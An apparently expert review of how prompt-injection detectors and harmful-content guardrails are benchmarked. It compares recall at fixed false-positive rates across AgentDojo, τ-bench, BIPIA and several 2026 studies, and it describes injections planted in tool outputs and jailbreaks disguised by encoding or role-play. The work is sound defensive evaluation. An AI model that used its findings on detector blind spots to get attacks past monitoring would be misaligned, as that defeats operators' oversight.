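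Among the existing detectors in the study, Prompt Guard had the highest AUC, at 0.874. InjecGuard, whose scores Liu later found to be identical to PIGuard's, had an AUC of 0.765. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of the injections and Prompt Guard 12.8%. Prompt Guard was ahead at 0.1%, and InjecGuard at 0.05%. Prompt Guard's lead in AUC is too large to come from false-positive rates below 1%, so it must also be ahead somewhere above 1%, which means the two ROC curves cross at least three times.

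Jacob and colleagues' own detector, a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters, caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. They trained it on the training half of their benchmark, which uses different source data from the test half but similar attack methods, so it had an advantage over the other detectors. A version the size of InjecGuard caught 43.2% at the same rate.

Meta has since replaced Prompt Guard. In its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, Meta tells developers to migrate to the new version, which comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, and labels text only as benign or malicious. On Meta's own test, reported in the model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, AUC rose only from 0.987 for the first version to 0.998 for the larger new one, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta credits a training change that reliably gives the highest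 scores to prompts similar to known injections.

### Fifteen detectors on the outputs an agent sees

Liu applied the 1% limit to fifteen downloadable detectors, released between 2023 and 2026, and to two general-purpose language models used as judges. Each judge was given the user's request and one tool output, and had to answer "Yes" if the output contained an attempt to get the assistant to go beyond that request. The judge's score was the probability of "Yes".

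A test like this needs tool outputs known to be benign. AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each simulated task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attacks, which produced 339 benign outputs from 97 tasks. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. An earlier attempt to label outputs by searching for the attack text failed because AgentDojo rewraps long text, so every output with one common attack was labelled benign.

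Liu built another set in the same way from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. The attacks in this set were in product names, because a marketplace seller could write those. The last set came from BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts instructions into e-mails, tables and answers to coding questions. All the attacks are fixed texts, so an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably get more attacks past it.

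The table gives the percentage of benign tool outputs that each detector flags at its default threshold, followed by its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Flagged by default, AgentDojo | Flagged by default, τ-bench | Recall at 1%, AgentDojo | Recall at 1%, τ-bench | Recall at 1%, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
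| Prismor | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Qwen judge | – | 4.4 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama judge | – | 5.4 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
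| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

A guardrail's default false-positive rate is a poor indicator of how well it distinguishes injections from benign text. At their default thresholds, TestSavant-L and ProtectAI v1 flag similar shares of benign AgentDojo outputs (3.2% and 3.5%), but at a false-positive rate of 1%, TestSavant-L catches about 40 times as many injections. JasperLS flags more than three quarters of benign outputs by default, but with a much higher threshold it catches 23.4% of the AgentDojo injections, eleven times as many as PIGuard.

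The default false-positive rates matter more to a team that installs a detector without changing its threshold, but they understate how many tasks would be blocked. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. PIGuard flags 29.5% of the outputs, which would block 59.8% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 would block 69.1%.

### Default recall beside recall at 1%

Liu's appendix gives default recall for two of the detectors and both judges. In the AgentDojo test with attacks, only the outputs without planted text count as benign, and PIGuard's default false-positive rate on those is 20.0%. The table also includes a variant of PIGuard for which Liu removed the field names from the tool outputs, leaving only the values. The fourth column shows the recall that the equal-variance formula predicts at a 1% false-positive rate, based on the default recall and false-positive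 rate.

| Detector | Default false-positive rate | Default recall | Predicted recall at 1% | Measured recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama judge | 11.8% | 87.0% | 49% | 55.3% |
| Qwen judge | 6.7% | 77.5% | 47% | 57.4% |
| PIGuard, values only | 6.7% | 74.3% | 43% | 3.0% |
| PIGuard | 20.0% | 73.1% | 19% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.0% | 58.6% | 10% | 0.5% |

Within this group, the two rankings differ only in the order of the judges, and the data are too imprecise to settle that order. The 95% interval for the Llama judge's recall at a 1% false-positive rate runs from 27% to 75%. A reader who had both rates at the default threshold would already have ranked the judges above PIGuard, because both judges' points dominate PIGuard's.

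However, the default rates don't show how large the gap is at a 1% false-positive rate. The Qwen judge and the values-only version of PIGuard have the same default false-positive rate and differ by three points in recall. At 1%, the judge catches 57.4% of injections and PIGuard catches 3.0%. At the default threshold, removing the field names cuts PIGuard's false alarms by two thirds with no loss of recall and raises d′ from about 1.5 to 2.2, but it hardly improves detection when false alarms have to be rare.

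PIGuard gives some harmless outputs, such as the password confirmation in Liu's example, scores close to 1. A threshold high enough to let nearly all of these through also lets most injections through. On a z-ROC plot, the line between PIGuard's default point and its 1% false-positive point has a slope of about 1.8, while the Qwen judge's slope is about 0.7. The equal-variance model predicts a slope of 1, so guardrails can depart from it in either direction, and d′ can overstate or understate how much a detector will catch at a stricter threshold.

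The ranking does reverse when PIGuard is compared with a detector that has a strict default threshold. When both are allowed 1% false positives, Prompt Guard 2 (22M) catches 60.9% of injections and PIGuard catches 2.1%. At default thresholds, PIGuard has the higher recall, at 73.1%. Prompt Guard 2 (22M) flags none of the benign AgentDojo outputs by default, so its default recall can't exceed 60.9%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 also flags almost nothing by default and catches 69.4% at 1%, so its default recall is probably below PIGuard's too.

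### The same reversal with macro-F1

Akinrele and Gowda found reversals with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the bad and benign classes and so reflects both kinds of error. They trained 16 detectors on 694 prompts and chose each detector's threshold to maximise macro-F1 on separate validation prompts. They kept those thresholds for three unfamiliar test sets and also measured recall at fixed false-positive rates. The results below are averages over three training runs. "Rules" are hand-written checks for signs of injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions.

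| Test set | Detector | Macro-F1 | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard injections | Text embeddings with rules | 0.730 | 6.3% | 23.6% | 41.0% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.643 | 10.0% | 30.8% | 47.3% |
| Harmful requests and everyday instructions | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 33.7% | 52.2% | 58.5% |
| | RoBERTa with rules | 0.750 | 45.6% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Injections and hard benign prompts | Word frequencies | 0.808 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
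| | DeBERTa | 0.731 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |

On the standard injections, the embedding detector has the highest macro-F1 of the 16 detectors. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, scores nearly nine points lower. Yet RoBERTa has higher recall at all three false-positive rates and a higher AUC (0.840 against 0.803). The threshold that suited RoBERTa on the validation prompts evidently worked poorly on the new ones. A developer would therefore do better with RoBERTa, unless they had to keep the validation threshold, in which case the embedding detector would be better.

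Akinrele and Gowda also tested the embedding detector without its rules. Its AUC and its recall at 1%, 5% and 10% did not change, but its macro-F1 on the standard injections fell from 0.730 to 0.715. The rules apparently changed some verdicts on uncertain prompts without changing the scores used to calculate AUC and recall.

With the hard benign prompts, DeBERTa has higher recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, and the word-frequency detector has higher recall at 10%, so the better choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. DeBERTa's lead is uncertain because its recall at 5% had a standard deviation of 37 points across training runs.

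### A comparison at default settings on BIPIA

Mozilla.ai compared ten injection detectors at their default settings in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025). The attacks were e-mails and tables from BIPIA, and the benign examples were 11,248 ordinary prompts from WildGuardMix, a data set for safety classifiers. Mozilla.ai reported precision, recall and F1, and we can calculate false-positive rates from these because the numbers of attacks and benign examples are known.

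| Detector | Precision, e-mails | F1, e-mails | Recall, e-mails | Recall, tables | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 56% |
| PIGuard | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.02 | about 6% |
| Harm Guard | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.09 | about 1% |

Deepset has perfect recall, but it also flags more than half of the benign prompts. On e-mails, PIGuard, Sentinel and Harm Guard have recalls from 0.46 to 0.96, but d′ is between 2.2 and 2.5 for all three. Subject to the usual doubts about d′, most of that spread in recall could come from differences in how strictly the models flag prompts. Harm Guard has by far the lowest F1 of the three, and it is the only one with a false-positive rate near the 1% that later researchers used.

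Strictness can't explain the results on tables. Sentinel's recall falls from 82% on e-mails to 2% on tables, although the benign prompts and thresholds, and therefore the false-positive rates, are the same. Mozilla.ai judged PIGuard to be strong because it was the only guardrail that did well on both sets. It also considered PIGuard permissive enough towards benign prompts, although PIGuard flagged about a quarter of them.

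A further problem is that the benign examples were a different kind of text from the attacks. An agent's detector has to tell injected e-mails from ordinary ones, but in this comparison it only had to tell injected e-mails from chat prompts. When Liu used clean e-mails, tables and code as the benign examples, PIGuard did even better, with 95.1% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. So Mozilla.ai was right that PIGuard detects BIPIA's attacks well, but it is doubtful that this result extends to indirect prompt injection in general.

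Liu left the detectors Deepset and fmops out of the main comparison because both flagged every benign README passage. Both are therefore unusable as shipped, but a detector that flags everything at a threshold of 0.5 may still rank inputs usefully. In the test by Jacob and colleagues, fmops caught 13.0% of injections at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the first Prompt Guard.

### Rankings that change with the test set

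Equalising false-positive rates makes the detectors equally strict on one set of benign inputs, but the resulting ranking may not hold on other inputs. Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how well rankings from different test sets agree. τ is the share of detector pairs ranked in the same order on two test sets, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

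The fifteen detectors' rankings on AgentDojo and BIPIA are almost uncorrelated (Kendall's τ = 0.01), with 53 of the 105 pairs of detectors in the same order on both benchmarks and 52 in the opposite order. PIGuard contributes to this by ranking first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo, but leaving it out raises τ only to 0.12. Kendall's τ is 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, values of this size could arise by chance, but they are also compatible with moderate agreement.

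The top of the ranking is more stable than it looks from these figures, at least for agents. Horizon-Labs leads both agent benchmarks, and Wolf Defender is second on one and third on the other. But Prismor, third on AgentDojo, catches 72.2% of attacks there and only 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron goes from 20.1% to 95.2%.

Changing only the wording of the attacks affects the ranking much less. Liu repeated the AgentDojo test with five other attack templates and the same tool outputs. The six best detectors stayed in the same order, and 97 of the 105 detector pairs kept their relative order, which gives a τ of about 0.85. Two of the new templates are variants of an old one, so this was a fairly mild change.

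False-positive rates carry over from one benchmark to another better than recall does. τ between the default false-positive rates on the two agent benchmarks is 0.67. But false-positive rates on ordinary text don't predict those on agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business e-mails, compared with 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs.

ProtectAI v2 also shows how much a detector's rank can depend on the test. It ranked last on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda tested the same model as part of LLM Guard, a security toolkit. On their set with hard benign prompts, it caught none of the injections at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.3% of them at 5%. On their standard injections, it had higher recall at both rates than the detectors they compared it with, even though they had not trained it on their data.

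### What the developers trained on

Liu attributes the changes in rank to the form of the training data. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which include 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. When Liu tested PIGuard only on attacks from the other half, none of which appear in the training data, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 95.1%, only slightly below the 97.9% on both halves together. Both halves contain the same kinds of attacks in the same kinds of documents, so even the unseen attacks resembled PIGuard's training data.

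The τ-bench test allows a more direct check of whether training on an attack helps PIGuard detect it. The test's 62 attacks come from InjecAgent, and PIGuard's training data includes 53 of them, but only as short prompts, never inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that carried one of the other nine. Training on the words of an attack didn't help when they appeared in an unfamiliar kind of text, though nine attacks are a small sample and may happen to be easier to detect.

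Horizon-Labs is the opposite case, and it also fits the explanation. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data, though that data does include injections planted in documents and tool responses. But only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough published data for an audit, and other detectors fit less well. Sheltron's developers say they trained it on agent inputs, yet it catches only a fifth of the AgentDojo injections. Prompt Guard 2 does well on both agent benchmarks, though its model card mentions no such training. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks resemble direct injections because they tell the model to ignore its instructions. That would help detectors such as Prismor, whose developers trained it on direct injections.

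The benchmarks also differ in what their injections ask the model to do. AgentDojo's all ask for an action, such as sending money, while some of BIPIA's ask for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard catches 93% of these harmless injections, the next best detector catches 39%, and the rest catch at most 20%. A detector's rank on BIPIA therefore depends partly on how many of the benchmark's injections are harmless, and an operator who worries mainly about unauthorised payments may not care about catching those.

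Mozilla.ai's later documentation addresses some of these problems. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same version of the test set, labels, metric, threshold policy and testing software, and each result can carry a warning that the developers trained on the test set. The *Prompt Guard 2* page lists a recall of 97% at the default threshold on attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. On another collection, its F1 is only 0.24, which would mean a recall of about 13% if the model raised no false alarms.

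### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Liu, Jacob and colleagues, and Akinrele and Gowda all set the 1% threshold on the test data itself. Jacob and colleagues write that they should have used separate validation data. Setting a threshold in advance can be difficult because small changes can matter. For the first Prompt Guard, raising it from 0.999 to 0.99988 cut false alarms by more than 40%.

The 585 outputs used to set the threshold in Liu's AgentDojo test appear to be 195 different outputs, each counted once for each of three attack templates, so 1% corresponds to about two different outputs.

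PIGuard shows how far a threshold calibrated on one dataset can miss its target false-positive rate on another. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flags 0.2% of BIPIA's benign inputs, so a team calibrating it on BIPIA for a 1% false-positive rate would choose a threshold of 0.5 or lower. That threshold would flag at least 20% of the benign outputs in the AgentDojo test, because 0.5 already flags 20% and a lower threshold can't flag fewer.

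## Do harmful-request guardrails differ in ability or in strictness?

Guardrails differ in both ability and strictness, and published rankings seldom separate the two. Researchers who test injection detectors often compare recall at equal false-positive rates, but three large comparisons from 2026 rank guards for harmful content at one setting each. Some of the gaps in these rankings have a third cause, which is that a guard and a test set can define "harmful" differently. Changing the threshold won't remove the resulting "errors".

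### Three rankings without a threshold sweep

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. They ranked the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen3Guard, with four billion parameters, had the highest recall, at 83.97%. GPT-OSS Safeguard, with 20 billion, had a recall of 25%.

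*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 guards on prompts, final answers, and reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that some models write before they answer. It ranks the guards by F1 and also charts both error rates.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including both specialised guards and general-purpose language models prompted to act as guards. It ranks them mainly by detection rate, which is another name for recall, and also reports false-positive rate, delay and cost.

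None of these rankings comes from varying a guard's threshold. The "threshold sensitivity" analysis by Harsh and colleagues varies the cut-off for labelling test texts unsafe. Most of their texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, where an automatic scorer has rated each text for toxicity, and they count a text as unsafe if its score exceeds 0.5. When they moved this cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7, Qwen3Guard always had the highest recall. That is not very reassuring, because Qwen3Guard flags about two thirds of all the texts and GPT-OSS Safeguard about one sixth. A guard that flags far more than its rivals will tend to have the highest recall wherever the cut-off is set.

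### Qwen3Guard in first and tenth place

Harsh and colleagues report each guard's recall and precision. Together with the share of unsafe texts, these determine its false-positive rate. The table gives the results for seven of the guards, with d′ and c from the equal-variance formulas. Qwen3Guard appears in both modes, but the ranking uses strict mode, which counts the "controversial" label as unsafe.

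| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.840 | 0.460 | 1.09 | −0.45 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.773 | 0.312 | 1.24 | −0.13 |
| WildGuard | 0.738 | 0.332 | 1.07 | −0.10 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.688 | 0.251 | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 0.468 | 0.069 | 1.40 | 0.78 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.455 | 0.119 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| Llama Guard | 0.333 | 0.110 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
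| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0.249 | 0.072 | 0.78 | 1.07 |

Qwen3Guard would fall from first place to tenth in loose mode. Harsh and colleagues report this drop and defend the strict setting as the right choice where safety is critical. They may be right, but the drop also means that changing a single guard's mode can move it across most of the ranking.

In loose mode, Qwen3Guard catches slightly more harmful requests than ShieldGemma with little more than half the false alarms, so the two guards differ in more than strictness. Qwen3Guard's loose point also dominates those of Llama Guard, GPT-OSS Safeguard and MetaHateBERT, the other three guards at the bottom of the ranking. These comparisons don't assume bell curves. The d′ values alone would suggest that the five highest-ranked guards in the table, from Qwen3Guard in strict mode down to ShieldGemma, differ mainly in strictness. ShieldGemma's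 d′ is almost the same as that of Qwen3Guard in strict mode, although its recall is 38 points lower.

The formula misses the difference because Qwen3Guard's d′ changes with its mode, from 1.09 to 1.40. On a z-ROC plot, the line through its two points has a slope of about 0.78, so the equal-variance assumption fails for this guard on these texts. Based on that line, Qwen3Guard would have a recall of about 56% at ShieldGemma's false-positive rate. Strictness then accounts for roughly 28 of the 38 points between the two guards, and ability for the other 10 or so. At Nemotron Safety's false-positive rate, Qwen3Guard would have a recall of about 75%, compared with Nemotron's 77%. The two are probably close in ability, and the seven points between them in the ranking come from strictness.

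For most of the guards, the confusion matrices that Harsh and colleagues publish show more false alarms than their precision figures imply. ShieldGemma's false-positive rate would be 26% from its matrix instead of 12%. The rates above come from the recall, precision and accuracy figures because those are consistent with one another. If the matrices are right, ShieldGemma and the guards below it have much lower ability than the table suggests, and Qwen3Guard's loose mode dominates them by a wider margin.

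Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger guards are no safer because recall is almost uncorrelated with size (r = 0.21). They suggest that developers may have trained the larger models to flag more cautiously. If so, the weak correlation would reflect strictness, and we can't tell from recall at a single setting whether larger guards are better at recognising harm.

### The published pairs in TRACE

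Wu and colleagues give exact values for both error rates in three cases:

| Guard and type of text | Missed | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B, prompts | 9.58% | 9.11% | 2.64 | 0.01 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, final answers | 10.60% | 14.76% | 2.29 | −0.10 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, reasoning traces | 13.65% | 15.77% | 2.10 | −0.05 |

These d′ values again assume equal variances, but the assumption matters less here than in most comparisons because the criteria are so similar. The first row can't be ranked against the others because classifying prompts is a different task from classifying answers or reasoning traces. The two YuFeng-XGuard rows can be compared, and they suggest a difference in the guard's ability to recognise harm. It is about equally strict on answers and traces, but it misses more harm and raises more false alarms on traces.

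For the other guards, Wu and colleagues describe which error is more common, which determines the sign of c. It is negative when the false-positive rate exceeds the miss rate, as it does for Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models. Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and GPT-OSS Safeguard have higher miss rates than false-positive rates, so their c is positive.

F1 does not show this difference, and it favours guards that flag readily. PolyGuard's rates imply that about 53% of the prompts in the test are unsafe, so a rule that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 70%. Five of the 18 guards score lower than that on prompts, including Llama Guard 4 at 66.5%. Its score is low partly because it flags less readily.

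ShieldGemma 2B behaved differently in two studies. Its F1 on prompts is 49.4%, and Wu and colleagues report that its recall is much higher than its precision. Precision must then be below 49.4%, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. In the study by Harsh and colleagues, the same model had a d′ of about 1.1 and missed more than half of the unsafe texts. Different test prompts could explain part of this. But because the model flagged too little in one study, and flagged too much and fell below chance in the other, it may have received an unsuitable instruction, or the testers may have misread its verdicts. ShieldGemma needs a written guideline for each request, so its strictness depends partly on who writes the guideline.

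### Jailbreaks in BELLS-O

In *BELLS-O*, Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, has the highest jailbreak detection rate, at 95.3%, but it also flags 81.9% of the benign prompts. The table lists it alongside three pairs of models from the same families. All rates are averages over four data sets, so d′ and c are only rough descriptions.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
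| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.76 | −1.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 2.31 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 2.25 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 1.82 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% | 1.38 | −0.04 |
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% | 1.20 | −0.06 |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% | 1.77 | 0.41 |

Lakera Guard ranks first because it flags prompts so readily. If an operator followed GPT-5.2's verdicts and also blocked other prompts at random until the false-positive rate reached 81.9%, they would catch 98% of the jailbreaks.

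Recall and the false-positive rate both fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while d′ barely changes. The newer model therefore seems to need stronger evidence to flag a request but to be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is better at this than 4.5, because its false-positive rate is much lower and its recall is no lower.

The two Ministral models differ in both ability and strictness. The larger one, with 14B parameters, has the lower recall. Waibl and colleagues take results like this to mean that more capable models raise fewer false alarms but don't miss fewer harmful requests. That is true of the models as tested, but if the equal-variance assumption holds for the 14B model, a threshold that matched the 3B model's false-positive rate would give it a recall of about 89%, compared with 74% for the 3B model. Without that assumption, the evidence that the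 14B model has greater ability is weaker, because mixing its verdicts with random blocking gives a recall of 75% at the same false-positive rate, only just above the 3B model's.

The Claude models are also a counterexample to a strong reading of *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, by Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) at the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI. The paper proposes that any attempt to let less harm through must reduce either usefulness or usability, and it counts false alarms as a loss of usability. This trade-off holds only while a guard's scores stay fixed.

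### How developers and operators set strictness

The most direct way to control the strictness of a guard that scores its inputs is to set a threshold on the probability of the word "unsafe". Qwen3Guard's two modes are a coarser version of this control. Wang and Li object that the modes apply to all kinds of harm at once, so an operator can't, for example, be strict about violence and lenient about politics.

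Developers also set strictness during training. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data led the guard to pass borderline texts that it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to create a "controversial" label for texts whose verdict depends on strictness. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model flagged more readily than the other. Each pair then judged the other half, and the texts on which the two models disagreed received the label.

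The largest Qwen3Guard has a headline average F1 of 90.0 on seven English sets of prompts, using whichever of its two modes scored better on each set. PolyGuard averages 87.0. With the mode fixed, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard. An operator who knows which mode suits their own policy can fairly expect some of the benefit of having two modes, but the 90.0 isn't a like-for-like comparison with guardrails that have one setting, because those couldn't be switched between sets.

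A third control is the wording of the policy. Some guards, including GPT-OSS Safeguard and Granite Guardian, classify text according to instructions that the operator supplies. Artificial Analysis had to write these for its comparison, which ranks guards by average F1. Its policy for GPT-OSS Safeguard exempts "benign mentions", such as a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history. Removing that exemption would probably make the guard flag more text, but it would also change the definition of harmful text that the guard applies.

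### System prompts and refusals

The best evidence on prompt wording comes from models' own refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. Each refusal counted as a flag, so refusing an unsafe request was a hit and refusing a safe one was a false alarm. The prompts formed eight families with different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each family had vague versions ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit versions, and explicit versions with a rule for uncertain cases.

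Average c was 0.302 with prompts that told models to prioritise refusing and 0.553 with prompts that told them to prioritise answering. The difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Models were also readier to refuse when prompts were more explicit. c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with prompts that gave a rule for uncertain cases.

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured effect sizes with partial η², the share of variation a factor explains after accounting for the other factors.

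| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

System prompts therefore mostly changed how readily the models refused. The models themselves differed greatly in both ability and strictness.

The contrast between d′ and c is real but smaller than the effect sizes suggest. Across prompt families, average d′ ranged from at most 2.25 to at least 2.46, a difference of 0.21, which is not far below the 0.25 for c. But the two measures are on different scales. A change of 0.25 in c moves the z values of both refusal rates by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in d′ moves each by only about 0.1, in opposite directions. For a model with a d′ of 2.36, the shift in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about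 4% to 7%. Partial η² exaggerates the contrast because c is half the sum of two z values, while d′ is their full difference. If the errors in the two rates are independent, c has half the standard error of d′, so a shift of a given size is easier to detect in c.

Some of the change in d′ may also come from its formula, which assumes a z-ROC slope of 1. If the slope were below 1, a change in strictness alone could raise c and d′ together, and the prompts that prioritised answering did produce both the highest c and a high d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth can't check this, because they drew their ROC curves from each model's average d′ rather than from a threshold sweep.

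The study is also limited by how few requests some models answered. Ten models answered 850 requests, but the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30. The set that all 13 models shared had just eight unsafe requests, so each one changed a model's recall by 12.5 percentage points. The main pattern held in that set and among the ten fully tested models.

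A refusal is also an imperfect sign that a model has recognised harm. The analysis counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, even when the request was unsafe and the model gave no harmful help. Clarifying questions made up about a third of all responses, so a high c may reflect a tendency to ask questions before refusing. A language model labelled the responses, and a human rater agreed with its labels on 69% of 105 responses from the frontier models. For these reasons, the results are only indirect evidence about separate guardrails. But they suggest that a developer who rewrites a guard's instructions and sees recall rise should check the false-positive rate before concluding that the guard has improved.

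### When the guard and the test define harm differently

Lakera Guard's false-positive rate of 81.9% has another explanation besides strictness. Waibl and colleagues made many of their benign test prompts by disguising harmless requests as jailbreaks, for example by encoding them or wrapping them in a role-play scenario. They label these prompts benign because they are measuring detection of harmful intent. A detector built to recognise jailbreaks responds to the disguise, so most of these flags may be correct if judged as jailbreak detection. The median false-positive rate on these disguised prompts was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models, which the team had asked to look for harm.

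On prompt injection, the mismatch put the general-purpose models at a disadvantage instead. They still had instructions to look for harm, which an injection need not contain. The best of them caught 69.2%, while PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction to look for injections might have narrowed the gap. So the jailbreak results don't give a buyer who wants to block every disguised prompt a reason to reject Lakera Guard, and the general-purpose models could still turn out to be good injection detectors.

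Recall by category can reveal this kind of mismatch. If two guards differed only in strictness, the stricter one would have higher recall in every category. In the data from Harsh and colleagues, ShieldGemma catches 96% of the texts about suicide and self-harm but only 14% of the profanity, while EthicalEye, a small classifier, catches 42% of the suicide and self-harm texts and 92% of the profanity. Changing either guard's threshold would not turn one pattern into the other. ShieldGemma's developers built it to detect sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, so swearing on its own is outside its task. Under Qwen3Guard's policy, by contrast, offensive language and insults count as unethical. A policy closer to the test's labels may therefore explain part of Qwen3Guard's lead over ShieldGemma and part of the 10 points attributed above to ability.

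The labels in that test are also rather arbitrary near the cut-off. When Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, a range they treat as reasonable, the share of texts labelled unsafe fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, so about two thirds of the texts changed label. Any guard, however good, will disagree with many of these labels, which helps explain why no guard in the table has a d′ above 1.4.

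Established test sets are also inconsistent. The largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation set in strict mode, and 76.0 and 81.3 in loose mode. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the reversal to Aegis being labeled under a stricter policy. WildGuard, which has only one mode, scores 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on the moderation set. The report suggests that some test sets label borderline prompts as safe on the assumption that the main model will answer them safely, while others label them as unsafe on the assumption that the guard should stop them at the input.

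Changing the mode can compensate for this difference only when one definition of harm is broader than the other, not when they cover different things. For example, the criterion that Artificial Analysis wrote for Granite Guardian lists jailbreak attempts among the content to block, but its policies for GPT-OSS Safeguard and ShieldGemma don't mention them. Under these instructions, Granite Guardian should flag a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper, while the other two could let it pass, so the three guards had slightly different tasks.

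General-purpose models apply their own definition of a harmful request. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), the French research centre that ran the predecessor of *BELLS-O*, warns that such a model's results may reflect its internal safety policy instead of its ability to detect misuse. To test for this, an evaluator could give every promptable guard the definition behind the labels, then have people review any remaining disagreements between the guards and the labels. Errors that remain after that review are better evidence about ability, and varying the threshold on the corrected labels would show how much of the remaining error is due to strictness.

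## How much does a ranking depend on the test prompts and their number?

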